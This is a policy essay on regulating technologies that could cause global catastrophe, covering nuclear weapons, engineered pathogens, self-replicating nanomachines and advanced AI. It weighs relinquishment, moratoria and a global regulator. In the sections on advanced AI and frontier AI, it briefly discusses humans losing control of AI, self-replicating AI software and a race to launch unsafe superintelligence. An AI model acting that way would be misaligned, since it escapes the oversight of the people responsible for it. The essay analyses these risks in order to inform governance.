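# Regulating technologies that could cause a global catastrophe

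## The threats and how the debate began

A global catastrophe is an event that kills a large part of humanity or wrecks the world economy for years. Nuclear weapons could cause one today. Engineered pathogens, advanced artificial intelligence and, more remotely, microscopic machines that copy themselves might one day be able to cause one too, through war, accident or misuse. The laws that govern these technologies are mostly national, but a catastrophe would harm people everywhere, including those whose own governments had regulated carefully. Scientists and politicians have argued about this problem since the first atomic bombs.

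Definitions of a global catastrophe differ slightly. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom counts any event at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall in world GDP of more than half that lasts over a decade. With about eight billion people alive, 15 percent means 1.2 billion deaths. Neither world war killed close to that share of the population. Bostrom set the threshold short of human extinction because he wanted to know when an outcome would be bad enough to outweigh reasonable objections to heavy surveillance or world government. *The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance* (Rhodes and Kemp, 2024) sets the threshold at 10 percent of the population, a difference that matters little to the argument over regulation. It reserves the term "existential risk" for threats of extinction or of a drastic and permanent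 setback to society.

Almost all of the technologies at issue are dual-use, meaning they have valuable peaceful uses as well as destructive ones. A nuclear reactor can produce both electricity and material for a bomb. Research on a dangerous virus can lead to a vaccine or a weapon, and Rhodes and Kemp point out that biological facilities, equipment and materials are also dual-use. A simple ban would therefore sacrifice some benefits, often large ones.

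### Why ordinary safety law is a poor guide

Legislatures mostly learned to regulate cars and medicines after those products had hurt people. In *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats*, James Hughes (2007) thought the familiar steps would still apply to far more dangerous technologies: investigating, informing the public, pressing for laws and agencies, and paying for research into safer designs. But he added that the rules would have to be global and in place before the first disaster.

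Regulations on these technologies would have to be global because a contagious virus that escapes from one careless laboratory can reach every other country, even those with strict rules. Unsafe cars, by contrast, mostly injure people in the country that allows them.

In *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000), the computer scientist Bill Joy drew attention to another difference. A bomb explodes only once, but robots, engineered organisms and nanomachines might copy themselves, so a small release could keep growing. Joy, then chief scientist at Sun Microsystems, knew the problem from computer networks, where a runaway program at worst disables a machine or takes down a network. He feared the same process in the physical world.

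He also thought that far fewer people could do the damage. The nuclear, biological and chemical weapons of the twentieth century required rare materials, secret information or large-scale work, while the newer technologies might require only knowledge. This matters because, as Bostrom argues, there are always some people who would destroy civilization even if it badly harmed them too. If one person in ten million wanted to do this, there would be about eight hundred of them, and the world's safety would depend on how hard the technology was to use.

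For *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk*, Nathan and Hyams (2021) interviewed 16 people who work on AI or biotechnology policy, including officials of the British government, the US Congress, the United Nations and the European Commission. Several said that governance of these risks is highly reactive and improves only after a sizeable disaster. A UN official responsible for health security told them in early 2020 that "if a crisis hits tomorrow, it's too late." The sample is small and grew out of personal contacts, so it records only informed opinion. Still, if the interviewees are right, governments rely on learning from disasters, but a global catastrophe would be too harmful a way to learn, and nobody could learn from extinction. Nathan and Hyams also note that people tend to judge how likely an event is by how often it has happened, which doesn't work for human extinction because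 there are no past cases to count.

### Four technologies

**Nuclear weapons.** The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. A bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very difficult and expensive to produce, which has done much to limit the number of owners. The Cold War arsenals reached about 70,000 warheads at their peak, yet by Bostrom's count in 2019 only nine states had nuclear weapons, and no group outside a government was known to have ever possessed one. Bostrom argues that if a bomb could have been made from a sheet of glass, some metal and a battery, any government that tried to suppress the secret would have failed sooner or later, and many cities would have been destroyed. The nuclear danger now comes from governments, through war or through a mistake. It is the only one of the four threats whose full destructive power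 already exists beyond doubt.

**Engineered pathogens.** Pathogens are cheaper to work with than fissile material, and they spread by themselves. Hughes recounts that Soviet scientists applied the new techniques of genetic recombination to smallpox, and that the Soviet weapons program explored combinations of anthrax, smallpox, plague and Ebola. By 2007 the genomes of many dangerous microbes were public. Researchers can also create a deadly virus by accident. Australian researchers trying to make a viral contraceptive for mice instead made a mousepox virus that killed every mouse. None of this shows that a small group could start a pandemic that kills a tenth of humanity. The Soviet program was a large state enterprise, and turning a published genome into a weapon would take much more work. The worry is that each improvement in tools lowers the skill and money needed for such an attempt.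 Bostrom names synthetic biology as a field in which one discovery could suddenly make individuals capable of mass killing.

**Self-replicating nanomachines.** In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer K. Eric Drexler described "assemblers", molecule-sized machines that would build products atom by atom. He warned that an assembler able to feed on living matter and copy itself might reduce the biosphere to dust in days. Nanotechnologists came to call this the "gray goo" problem. In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (2000), Robert Freitas calculated how fast such destruction could happen.

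Freitas starts from exponential growth. If machines take a time τ to copy themselves, and every new part goes to work at once, their total mass grows from *m* to *M* in a time of τ × ln(*M*/*m*). He assumes that the smallest workable replicator would have some 70 million atoms and take about 100 seconds to copy itself. The carbon in all living things would be enough for about 1.2 × 10¹⁵ kilograms of such machines. For growth from a single replicator to that mass, the logarithm is about 76, so the whole conversion would take some 7,600 seconds. Freitas rounds this theoretical minimum to 10,000 seconds, a little under three hours.

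In practice, replicators that drifted on the wind from one site would need weeks to cover the Earth, although an attacker could shorten this by releasing them in many places. The heat they gave off would also limit their speed, and that limit would be harder to avoid. In the designs that Freitas thought foreseeable, the machines would release about 100 million joules for every kilogram they built. Even if the Earth's surface warmed to the boiling point of water, the last doubling of the population would take around 12 days. To keep the warming to about 4°C, which he put near the threshold for immediate detection, the replicators would have to spread their work over about 20 months, which would give people time to respond.

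He argued that the defenders would have other advantages. They could build and position their countermeasures in advance. Their machines would not need to copy themselves or hide, and disabling a complex machine is easier than building one. He also thought that replicators able to eat the biosphere were very unlikely to arise by accident, because designing them would take long, deliberate work.

These reasons are good, but they depend partly on the world having prepared, as one of Freitas's own scenarios shows. Airborne, solar-powered replicators could block out the sun in about two days. Instruments of the time could detect a dimming of 1 percent, but complete darkness would follow only three and a half hours later. Freitas replied that better dust monitors might give earlier warning, that growth would slow once the machines shaded one another, and that a fleet of defensive nanorobots could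 sweep the atmosphere with fine nets in a day. But someone would have to build that fleet beforehand. He still called for an immediate international moratorium on experiments with free-foraging artificial life in nonbiological hardware, constant infrared monitoring of the Earth from satellites, and a long research program on defenses.

Drexler (2004), in *You have been 'grey gooed'*, later complained that talk of runaway replicators had drawn attention away from more serious issues. He wrote that molecular manufacturing does not need replicators, because systems that cannot copy themselves are simpler and more efficient. If so, a manufacturer would have little reason to build replicators that could run away, and the remaining fear is that someone would build them on purpose. Replicating nanomachines are still hypothetical. Researchers can now remove and place chosen atoms with molecular tools,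 but according to *Mechanosynthesis*, a review of this work, the experiments do not amount to a molecular assembler. Ventura (2026), in *Engines of Creation at 40*, wrote that the molecular nanofactory "remains a long-term goal."

**Advanced AI.** Joy took this fear largely from the roboticist Hans Moravec, who expected superior robots to outcompete people for matter, energy and space until humans could no longer afford to live. Joy thought that computers powerful enough for an intelligent robot might exist by 2030. Researchers have since described other routes to disaster, some involving the older threats. ABC News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026) lists an AI that designs an unstoppable disease and one that sets off a nuclear war. Another concern is that humans could lose control of AI systems. The AI company Anthropic accepts in *When AI builds itself* that systems able to build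 their own successors might make this more likely.

In 2007, Hughes put AI last among the three emerging threats and introduced it with the words "most speculatively," but that ranking is now out of date. AI agents now write and run code and delegate hours of work to other agents. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, mostly because AI was helping with the research. Self-replication, the property that alarmed Joy, may also arrive in software soon. Wright's *AI Could Soon Feed On Smart Devices Like a 'Digital Slime Mold'* (2026) reported Anthropic research which found that self-replicating AI could be months away, though the company had not built a fully autonomous one.

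### From the atomic bomb to frontier AI

The debate began with the development of the atomic bomb. Before the first atomic test in 1945, the physicist Edward Teller calculated that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. According to Hughes, the senior physicist Arthur Compton suggested that a risk of three in a million would be too high, and the team had shown by the time of the test that ignition was impossible. After the war, many scientists wanted the world to renounce nuclear weapons or place atomic energy under international control. Albert Einstein told the United Nations in 1947 that peace required a supranational authority with real powers, but governments did not create one.

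Joy's essay of April 2000 extended the argument to genetics, nanotechnology and robotics. He called for relinquishment, a decision not to develop certain technologies or pursue the knowledge behind them. Freitas published his calculations the same month, partly in response. ETC, a group critical of new technologies, later demanded a moratorium on nanotechnology until researchers had investigated its safety. In 2007 Hughes agreed with Joy about the danger but proposed a global regulator instead of relinquishment.

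In 2019, Bostrom widened the question from particular technologies to invention in general. His vulnerable world hypothesis holds that some level of technology will almost certainly devastate civilization unless policing and global governance become far stronger than they are now. He regards the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

The proposals of 2025 and 2026 mostly concern frontier AI, the most capable general models at a given time. METR's estimate came out amid calls for a slowdown, according to the headline of Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). The estimate is uncertain. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks, and that Anthropic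 redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Lorica nonetheless took the finding seriously enough to ask what a regulator should count as AI-driven self-improvement. Legislators in 2026 have to settle such definitions, which Hughes could leave for later.

### Three answers

Some people would give up the most dangerous technologies, either permanently or until stated conditions are met. Others would keep the technologies but have a global regulator inspect laboratories and punish violations. A third group prefers national rules, competition and resilience (a society's ability to withstand a shock and recover from it). This group often sees a global regulator as unworkable or as a threat itself.

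All three have to decide how much precaution an uncertain catastrophe justifies. Much else depends on facts. Relinquishment and global regulation both require states to restrain themselves together and inspectors to catch those that cheat. The best evidence on whether this can happen is the record of past treaties. National rules will be sufficient only if they reach far enough, and resilience will work only if protective technology keeps pace with destructive technology. A body strong enough to prevent a catastrophe could be more dangerous than the technologies it controls.

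## The case for giving up the most dangerous technologies

Joy's case for relinquishing the most dangerous technologies starts from his fears about self-replication and about the power that knowledge alone might give to small groups. In *Technology and Humanity Reach A Crossroads*, a talk he gave in October 1999, Joy (2000) warned about small groups but asked only for a discussion of what humanity wanted to become. Six months later, in "Why the future doesn't need us", he called for relinquishment.

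Joy's essay also argued against relying on defenses. Drexler had proposed an "active shield", a kind of immune system for the biosphere that would destroy hostile replicators. Joy answered that the shield would be very dangerous because it might malfunction and attack the biosphere, and he expected similar trouble with shields against engineered organisms and robots. He also doubted that any defense would be ready in time. If governments could neither control everyone who had the knowledge nor protect people from its misuse, he thought the only realistic alternative was to give up the most dangerous technologies by "limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge" (quoted in Hughes). He cited the American renunciation of biological weapons as a precedent, and he wanted scientists to adopt a code of conduct like the Hippocratic oath.

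The step about defenses is open to dispute, because Freitas's calculations suggested that defenders who prepared in advance could stop runaway nanomachines. If so, Joy's conclusion doesn't follow for that technology. The step about knowledge makes his own remedy hard to enforce, since inspectors can monitor a uranium plant but not what people know. Bostrom illustrates this with an imaginary nuclear bomb made of glass, metal and a battery. If the US government had responded by banning nuclear physics outside a few secure laboratories, it would have had to close university physics departments without explaining why. The expelled students would have wondered what the secret was, some would have worked it out, and scientists abroad would have found it independently. Ease of use therefore strengthens the case for giving up a technology but also makes it harder to get everyone to comply.

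### How much to give up

In *Promise + Peril*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2000) agreed with Joy about the dangers and the need for some relinquishment, but disagreed about how much. At one extreme, the terrorist Ted Kaczynski wanted to give up all modern technology. Others would give up a whole field, such as nanotechnology. Kurzweil thought this unworkable because nanotechnology results from miniaturization in many industries and is not a single project that someone could cancel. He favored "fine-grained" relinquishment, meaning a ban on one line of work within a field. His example was a guideline from the Foresight Institute, which Drexler founded. Under it, nanotechnologists would not build machines able to replicate in a natural environment, but could still build replicators that had to get their instructions from a secure central server.

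Unlike either kind of ban, a moratorium halts work only until stated conditions are met. It can cover a whole field or a single experiment.

ETC Group's immediate demand in *The Big Down* (2003) was that governments stop the commercial production of new nanomaterials while a global process evaluated their effects on health, the environment and society. The group complained that regulators in rich countries had no policy even for the nanoparticles already on sale. It was stricter about molecular manufacturing, the atom-by-atom construction that Drexler had described, which it said must not proceed "even in the laboratory" until society had broadly understood and assessed it. The proposed moratorium was therefore narrower than the halt to all nanotechnological research that Hughes describes.

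Most of the proposed moratorium on nanotechnology had little to do with a global catastrophe. ETC Group's *Size Matters!* (2003) repeated the call for one because companies were selling materials that nobody had tested for safety. According to Times Higher Education's *Renewed calls for assessment of nanotechnology risks*, the group dismissed gray goo as a "red herring" and was more worried about "green goo" from the merging of nanotechnology with biology. Governments did not impose the moratorium. Its condition for molecular manufacturing was also vague, since "broad societal understanding" cannot be measured.

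### Mirror-image bacteria

The clearest recent example of fine-grained relinquishment concerns mirror bacteria. Many biological molecules could exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right hand, but life uses only one of them. The World Health Organization's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) explains that natural amino acids are almost all left-handed and natural sugars right-handed. A mirror bacterium would have every such molecule reversed. The immune systems of people, animals and plants evolved to recognize ordinary bacteria, as did the viruses and other predators that attack bacteria in the wild. Mirror bacteria might escape all of them, infect many species and spread through the environment like an invasive plant. Most antibiotics would also fail, because they fit only targets of the usual handedness.

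Nobody has made a mirror organism, and WHO reports an estimate that the ability is at least a decade away. In December 2024, 38 scientists from nine countries wrote in the journal *Science* that nobody should create one "unless compelling evidence emerges" that mirror life would not be extraordinarily dangerous. They wanted the ban to cover even organisms with built-in safety mechanisms. Several of the scientists who now oppose making mirror bacteria previously tried to make them, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American research institute.

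Some scientists were less convinced. One of them, a Dr. Perrin, complained that the analysis lacked a deeper discussion of how the immune system might respond and of the many drugs that might help, according to the American Association of Immunologists (AAI 2025). WHO is more pessimistic about drugs. It expects that a few existing antibiotics would work and that researchers could develop new ones, but it thinks protecting every vulnerable species would probably be impossible. Perrin's doubts are a good reason to study the immune response further, but a weaker reason to build the organism, since an error could be irreversible.

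By 2026 the proposal had official support but was not law. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium, while Britain's main research funder only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that someone might misuse. In July the United States Government (2026) adopted a policy that stops federal funding for several kinds of life-science research, including work on mirror life, which it declared nobody should undertake "in any circumstance". In September Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, noted that no government had yet passed a law against mirror life. The American policy works through federal funding, and Congress would have to approve controls on privately funded research in the United States.

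BBC Science Focus reports that the UN's scientific advisory board found in March 2026 that the ability to develop mirror life was growing, and that laboratories had already built several of its basic parts, including enzymes. According to United Nations University, the board considers the risk from mirror molecules low and the risk from self-replicating mirror life extraordinarily high. It is hard to decide where between the two research should stop. Some scientists would draw the line at a mirror ribosome, a mirror-image version of the structure that cells use to build proteins.

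### Superintelligence

The best-known proposals for a moratorium now concern AI. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks, published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that would outperform all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists who developed modern AI. They want the prohibition to last until there is broad scientific consensus that superintelligence can be developed safely and controllably, and strong public support for developing it. The statement sets no technical limit, so a company could not tell from it which projects to stop. It also leaves open who would decide whether a consensus existed.

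A month later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that has long warned of human extinction from AI, published a detailed draft of an international agreement. It would forbid anyone to train an AI model with more than 10²⁴ computing operations. Developers could train models with between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations under monitoring. Anyone with a computing cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips would have to keep it in a monitored facility. These limits are low. OpenAI used about 3 × 10²³ operations to train GPT-3, released in 2020, and the research group Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵, or about 20 times the proposed maximum.

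A limit on computing power would not be enough by itself, because better methods let a developer build a more capable model with the same number of operations. The draft would also prohibit research that advances toward superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to check. People could keep using existing AI systems. The halt would have no fixed end date and would last until AI development could continue without catastrophic risks.

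Neither proposal had become law by December 2026. The institute had conceded that the political will for its agreement did not yet exist, and AI companies have since released much more capable models.

### What Hughes's objections rule out

Hughes thought relinquishment would sacrifice large benefits, prevent defensive research, leave people exposed to natural disasters and fail to win political support. He directed these objections at bans on entire technologies, and they are much weaker against some of the narrower proposals.

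He expected biotechnology, nanotechnology and AI to cure diseases, provide new sources of energy and make industry cleaner. He thought research on aging might save billions of lives this century. Kurzweil made a similar point by asking whether anyone would tell cancer patients that all bioengineered treatments were canceled because somebody might misuse the same tools. This is a very strong objection to renouncing a whole field, but it barely applies to a ban on mirror bacteria. Their main use would be to produce mirror-image molecules for medicine, and WHO expects that chemists could make enough of these molecules without the bacteria.

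Bostrom gives laser isotope separation, a way of enriching uranium with lasers, as another example of a technology that could be banned with little loss. It could make bomb material easier to produce, and it is not needed, because other enrichment methods already supply reactor fuel. The ban would not affect nuclear power or the rest of nuclear physics.

A moratorium on superintelligence would mean giving up far more than either of these bans. People would keep the AI they have but lose whatever better systems would have contributed during the halt, perhaps including new medicines. The loss would depend on how long the halt lasted. Scientists who disagree about the danger today might not reach a consensus for decades, and if nobody could satisfy the condition for lifting the moratorium, it would in practice be a permanent ban.

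History supports the objection that a ban would weaken defense. The Soviet Union and several other countries secretly expanded their biological weapons programs after signing the Biological Weapons Convention, the 1972 treaty that bans them. Hughes argued that a complete ban on work with smallpox, anthrax or Ebola would stop law-abiding countries from developing vaccines and detectors against an attack by states or terrorists that ignored the ban.

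The new American policy is a test case because it combines narrow prohibitions with broad ones. It denies funding to mirror life research and to experiments that might make any pathogen spread more easily or escape the immune system. In Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026), infectious disease experts warn that these restrictions could leave the country less prepared for outbreaks. Officials had already suspended 40 projects in 2025, and Huxiu reports that the suspensions continue. About half of the projects concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch has long wanted stricter rules for risky pathogen research, but he told the same publication that this policy could be either too loose or too strict.

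Hughes was right that broad or vague prohibitions can stop the work that would protect people. A mirror-life ban should do less harm to defensive research as long as it allows work on mirror molecules, which researchers could use to look for treatments without making a living organism. The AI moratorium is harder to reconcile with safety research, because researchers could study existing models but not the more powerful systems whose safety they would have to establish before the halt could end.

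Natural threats are another reason not to give up biotechnology. Research into biological weapons also helps against diseases such as SARS and avian flu, and Hughes hoped that new technologies would make people less vulnerable to earthquakes, floods and asteroid impacts. He suggested that renouncing technology might be riskier over several decades than continuing with it, though he admitted this was at the edge of what anyone could predict. Mirror bacteria are also an exception here. According to WHO, they could not evolve from existing life, so humanity has no natural version to prepare for. Halting AI development would delay some help against natural threats, and the delay would matter much more if the halt lasted thirty years rather than three.

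The remaining difficulty is political. The postwar campaign to renounce nuclear weapons failed because the nuclear powers thought they needed the weapons. Hughes concluded that completely prohibiting a dual-use technology had never been politically feasible. Kurzweil argued that banning a broad field would drive the work underground and leave only terrorists and other irresponsible people with the expertise.

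Both arguments depend on somebody badly wanting the technology. The Carnegie Endowment contrasts nuclear weapons, which gave their owners a strategic advantage, with mirror bacteria, which appear to have no substantial benefits. That lack of benefits probably explains why some scientists voluntarily gave up the goal of creating mirror bacteria. By contrast, the companies and governments that would have to stop developing superintelligence expect enormous wealth or power from continuing. Political resistance is therefore the most serious of the four objections to the AI moratorium. It would apply equally to Hughes's own alternative, a global regulator. He acknowledged that powerful transnational agencies might sound as "quixotic" as abolishing emerging technologies.

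All four objections hold against renouncing whole fields. A ban on one line of work can avoid the first three if the work has a clear boundary and small benefits, and such a ban has a fair chance of political support. The AI moratorium can avoid the objections about benefits and natural disasters only if it is short, and there is no good solution yet to the problem of adoption. If superintelligence is as dangerous as the signatories fear, a halt could still be worth attempting despite its drawbacks.

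The bans that hold up best also do the least to address Joy's original worry. Scientists recognized the danger of mirror bacteria at least a decade before anyone would be able to make them, and almost nobody needed them. But Joy feared technologies that people would want very much, and discoveries whose danger might become clear only after the knowledge had spread.

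## The case for a global regulator that can inspect and enforce

Hughes argued that the threats from dangerous technologies are real, and that a possible global catastrophe deserves a response even if its probability is low. He expected people to go on developing these technologies, and thought bans would fail because too many governments and companies want the benefits. Voluntary codes and national laws help, in his view, but leave gaps. He therefore wanted global agencies with the power to inspect laboratories and compel governments to enforce the rules.

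Hughes valued codes of ethics and export controls mainly as ways to gain time. In 2004 the US government set up an expert board to advise on biological research that terrorists could use, but its advice covered only federally funded work in the United States. The main international guidelines on genetically modified food were voluntary. The UN Security Council required every state to keep weapons technology away from terrorists and other private groups, but he thought most countries failed to bring their laws into line with such agreements.

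These gaps are good evidence that voluntary and national measures were insufficient in 2007, but they do not establish that a global agency would do better. Hughes relied on the example of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, to argue that it would. The IAEA monitors peaceful nuclear work and investigates suspected weapons programs. He called the progress slight, but the model is attractive because a country can accept inspectors and keep its nuclear power stations. A regulator thus avoids one of the two main obstacles he saw, reluctance to give up a technology's benefits. It does nothing to remove the other, which is that governments and companies do not want outsiders in their laboratories.

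In 2001 the United States rejected a draft protocol for verifying compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention, but it remained a party to the convention. Hughes wrote twice, incorrectly, that it withdrew. The reasons he gave, protecting companies' secrets and the secrecy of biodefense research, make more sense as reasons for refusing inspection. The rejection of the protocol also illustrates the problem he described better than a withdrawal would, because the government refused inspection even though it still accepted the ban.

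The nuclear agency has since become a popular model for AI. In spring 2023, three cofounders of OpenAI, including Sam Altman, proposed an equivalent for superintelligence, and the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, soon supported the idea (Carnegie Endowment, 2024). The endowment itself expected several overlapping institutions to emerge instead of a single agency. Founding Fuel's *Why AI Needs a New Safety Architecture* (2026) describes a more recent proposal for a global compact on extreme AI risks. The proposal starts from a premise close to Hughes's, that some failures might be too catastrophic and irreversible to learn from.

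### What the agencies would do

Hughes wanted monitoring even more intrusive than nuclear inspection. Building a nuclear weapon takes large plants, but a small laboratory can do dangerous work in biology or nanotechnology, and even inspectors free to go anywhere at any time might never find that laboratory. He therefore proposed automated systems that would search the whole world for signs of trouble. His examples included Freitas's heat-sensing satellites and WHO's Global Outbreak Alert and Response Network, which aims to spot new epidemic diseases quickly, identify the pathogen and help produce vaccines. For AI, he wanted the groups that fight computer viruses to work with police and military cyber units and look for programs that had begun to act on their own.

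Most of these systems would raise an alarm only after something had escaped. That helps with an outbreak that doctors can contain, but much less with one that spreads faster than anyone can make a vaccine. His view of AI is also out of date. He thought the idea of a "facility" was irrelevant to AI research, but companies now train the most capable models in large data centers. The draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute depends on monitoring these data centers.

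The laboratory rules would apply before anything could escape. Laboratories would have to account for their materials and specimens, keep records, and train and vet their workers. Hughes also adopted a proposal by the Harvard biologist George Church for regulating DNA synthesizers, machines that assemble genetic sequences to order. Each machine would carry an electronic locator and software that blocked the production of dangerous pathogens. Manufacturers could sell only to approved laboratories, and an international authority would keep a register. The synthesizer rules are probably the most practical part of the regime, because officials can count machines more easily than they can track knowledge. Bostrom suggests going further and limiting ownership of synthesizers to a small number of closely monitored companies, which would make DNA for everyone else.

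Review before publication would be harder to run. National and international authorities would examine certain kinds of research from universities, companies and governments and remove dangerous details. Joy and Kurzweil, who had disagreed about relinquishment, jointly condemned the online publication of the 1918 influenza genome in 2005 and called for international agreements to limit such releases. Bostrom regards censorship as a stopgap at best, because another laboratory may still discover what a reviewer has kept out of a journal.

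The regime would also pay for research, because companies have little reason to develop defenses against a hypothetical disaster. The American Bioshield program offered billions of dollars for vaccines and treatments against biological weapons, but drug companies stayed away because governments would be the main buyers. Hughes wanted a special tax on companies that profit from the risky technologies to fund safer designs and defenses.

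He expected open societies to be easier to monitor, because trade unions and campaign groups could watch research and raise the alarm. He thought the main threats came from secret military programs and from groups hiding in closed states. Inspectors could expect the least help in those cases, so the regulator's success would depend heavily on what happened when a government refused to cooperate.

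Hughes wanted agreed triggers for penalties ranging from economic sanctions to military force. One of his precedents was intellectual property law, under which states must stop domestic firms from violating foreign patents and copyrights or face sanctions. The other was the Genocide Convention, which he thought should oblige states to admit investigators and oblige the Security Council to stop the killing. He admitted that this had failed in Darfur, where the UN could not mobilize force against Sudan. The UN had also been unable to compel Iraq, Iran or North Korea to cooperate with weapons inspectors. It had more than 100,000 peacekeeping personnel in the field at the time, but its members would not let it create a force to enforce world law.

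He did not explain who would decide that a government had met a trigger condition, or how an agency could use force against a state with nuclear weapons. Until someone answers those questions, such a regime would probably constrain weak states much more than strong ones.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

The vulnerable world hypothesis supports a broader case for strong institutions because it does not depend on any particular technology. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most of the balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and others have been shades of gray. The hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it.

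The words "by default" are important. They refer to what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition", a description of the present world with three features:

- States have a limited capacity for preventive policing. They cannot reliably stop a person or small group from doing something illegal, even if more than 99 percent of the population strongly opposes it.
- The world has a limited capacity for global governance. It has no reliable way to make states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
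- People and states have diverse motives. Many act largely out of self-interest, and a few would be willing to destroy civilization.

Bostrom describes four types of vulnerability in such a world.

In what Nick Bostrom calls a Type 1 vulnerability, destruction becomes so easy that a few malicious people could devastate civilization. The standard example is his hypothetical bomb made of glass, metal and a battery. Both the ease and the amount of harm matter. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one crude nuclear device, most cities would probably survive. If the same team could make a pathogen in a year that would kill billions after a single release, he thinks civilization would probably collapse within a few years.

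Type 2a concerns powerful actors, usually states, that have strong incentives to use their destructive power. Bostrom imagines a Cold War in which whoever struck first would win. In reality, by the mid-1960s both superpowers had nuclear forces, notably on submarines, that could survive an attack, so neither could expect to escape retaliation. If submarines had been easy to track and missile launches hard to detect, each side might have attacked for fear that the other was about to. Bostrom adds that a race to build superintelligence could create a similar danger, because a developer might launch an unsafe system to avoid losing.

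In a Type 2b vulnerability, very many people each do a little harm. Bostrom's example is a world in which greenhouse gases cause 15 or 20°C of warming instead of about 3°C. No single driver or factory would cause the disaster, but almost everyone would have a reason to keep burning fuel. Bostrom guesses that saving less than 1 percent of their annual income might tempt half the world's population into such an activity.

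Type 0 is an accident caused by bad luck. People would go ahead with the technology even if they all cooperated, because they wrongly believed it was safe enough. Bostrom's example is a physics experiment that turns ordinary matter into "strange matter" and destroys the planet. Physicists put the chance of this close to zero, but calculations can contain mistakes. Scientists predicted that the American Castle Bravo test of 1954 would yield six megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that only one of the two forms of lithium in the bomb would contribute to the explosion.

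The types call for different remedies:

| Type | Source of the danger | Policing within states | Governance between states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A few people can cause mass destruction | Essential | Needed if some states refuse to police |
| 2a | Powerful states have incentives to cause destruction | Little help, and possibly harmful | Essential |
| 2b | Many people each do a little harm | Ordinary enforcement is usually enough | Needed if some states leave the effort to others |
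| 0 | A technology has a hidden risk | Little direct help | Some help, if it stops others from rushing ahead |

The entries for Type 0 are partly inferred, because Bostrom says only that a cautious first developer would help as long as less cautious ones did not follow. Policing might worsen Type 2a because governments with more control over their populations can also fight larger wars, as the history of conscription and war propaganda suggests.

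The table also shows how much Hughes was asking of his agencies. Registering DNA synthesizers and vetting laboratory workers would reduce Type 1 risks, and a government could do much of this within its own borders. Stopping an arms race requires power over governments, which is harder to obtain.

Bostrom considered two other general remedies and found them weak. Stopping all technological development would be unrealistic and extremely damaging. Making people less destructive would achieve surprisingly little against Type 1 threats, as a rough calculation shows. Nobody knows how many would-be destroyers it would take for a new technology to devastate civilization. Suppose this threshold could lie anywhere in a range spanning three to six orders of magnitude, with each order equally likely. Halving the number of such people lowers it by log₁₀ 2, or about 0.3 of an order of magnitude. The chance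 that this takes the number from above the threshold to below it is 0.3 divided by three to six, or roughly 5 to 10 percent, which matches the reduction in risk Bostrom considers plausible.

Bostrom doubts that there would be time to act if governments waited until a specific danger appeared. A biologist might publish a result, and the next week a blogger might explain how anyone could use it to kill millions. Governments could then have only days or hours to respond, while international agreements often take decades. During the Cold War, both superpowers knew that a nuclear war could destroy them, yet they achieved only limited disarmament. He concludes that some capacities would have to exist in advance, perhaps even the means to watch everyone continuously.

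The strength of this argument depends on how likely the hypothesis is to be true, which Bostrom leaves open. He mentions the downsides of stronger policing and global governance but does not weigh them, so he gives a reason for building these institutions without concluding whether they should be built overall. He also does not argue for an international agency in particular. In theory, a superpower dominant enough to impose its will in an emergency would do just as well, so the case for a regulator that answers to all states needs further arguments.

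### A treaty for emerging technologies

A global regulator would need a legal basis. Wilson, in *Minimizing Global Catastrophic and Existential Risks from Emerging Technologies through International Law*, proposed a single treaty covering bioengineering, nanotechnology and AI. He thought the existing treaties on biodiversity and biological weapons, which were written for other purposes, would need radical changes to deal with these risks. A new treaty could also cover other technologies as they appeared. It would have to apply to every country, because otherwise researchers could move their work to one outside the treaty. The American physicist Richard Seed, who wanted to be the first to clone a human, threatened to go to Mexico or Japan if the United States banned it.

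The treaty would give the precautionary principle more force than it usually has. Many agreements provide only that scientific uncertainty is no reason to postpone action, which Wilson points out does not oblige anyone to act. Under his treaty, a body of experts would decide when the evidence gave "reasonable grounds for concern" about a technology. Every member state would then have to regulate or even prohibit it, and developers could continue only if they rebutted the concern. If nobody could estimate the probability of a catastrophe, the experts would consider the worst case, and states would have to take inexpensive precautions against it, such as a failsafe in any superintelligent AI that controls weapons.

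Wilson modeled this body on the US Environmental Protection Agency. Scientists, lawyers, officials and representatives of civil society would sit on it, and it could issue permits, ban technologies and set safety rules for laboratories. A majority or two-thirds of the member states could overrule it. A similar vote could approve treaty changes proposed by the experts, and these would bind every member, including those that voted against them. He took this idea from the Montreal Protocol, whose parties can tighten limits on ozone-depleting chemicals by a two-thirds vote. States would find such binding votes much harder to accept for AI or biodefense, because an outvoted government might have to stop work it considered vital to its security.

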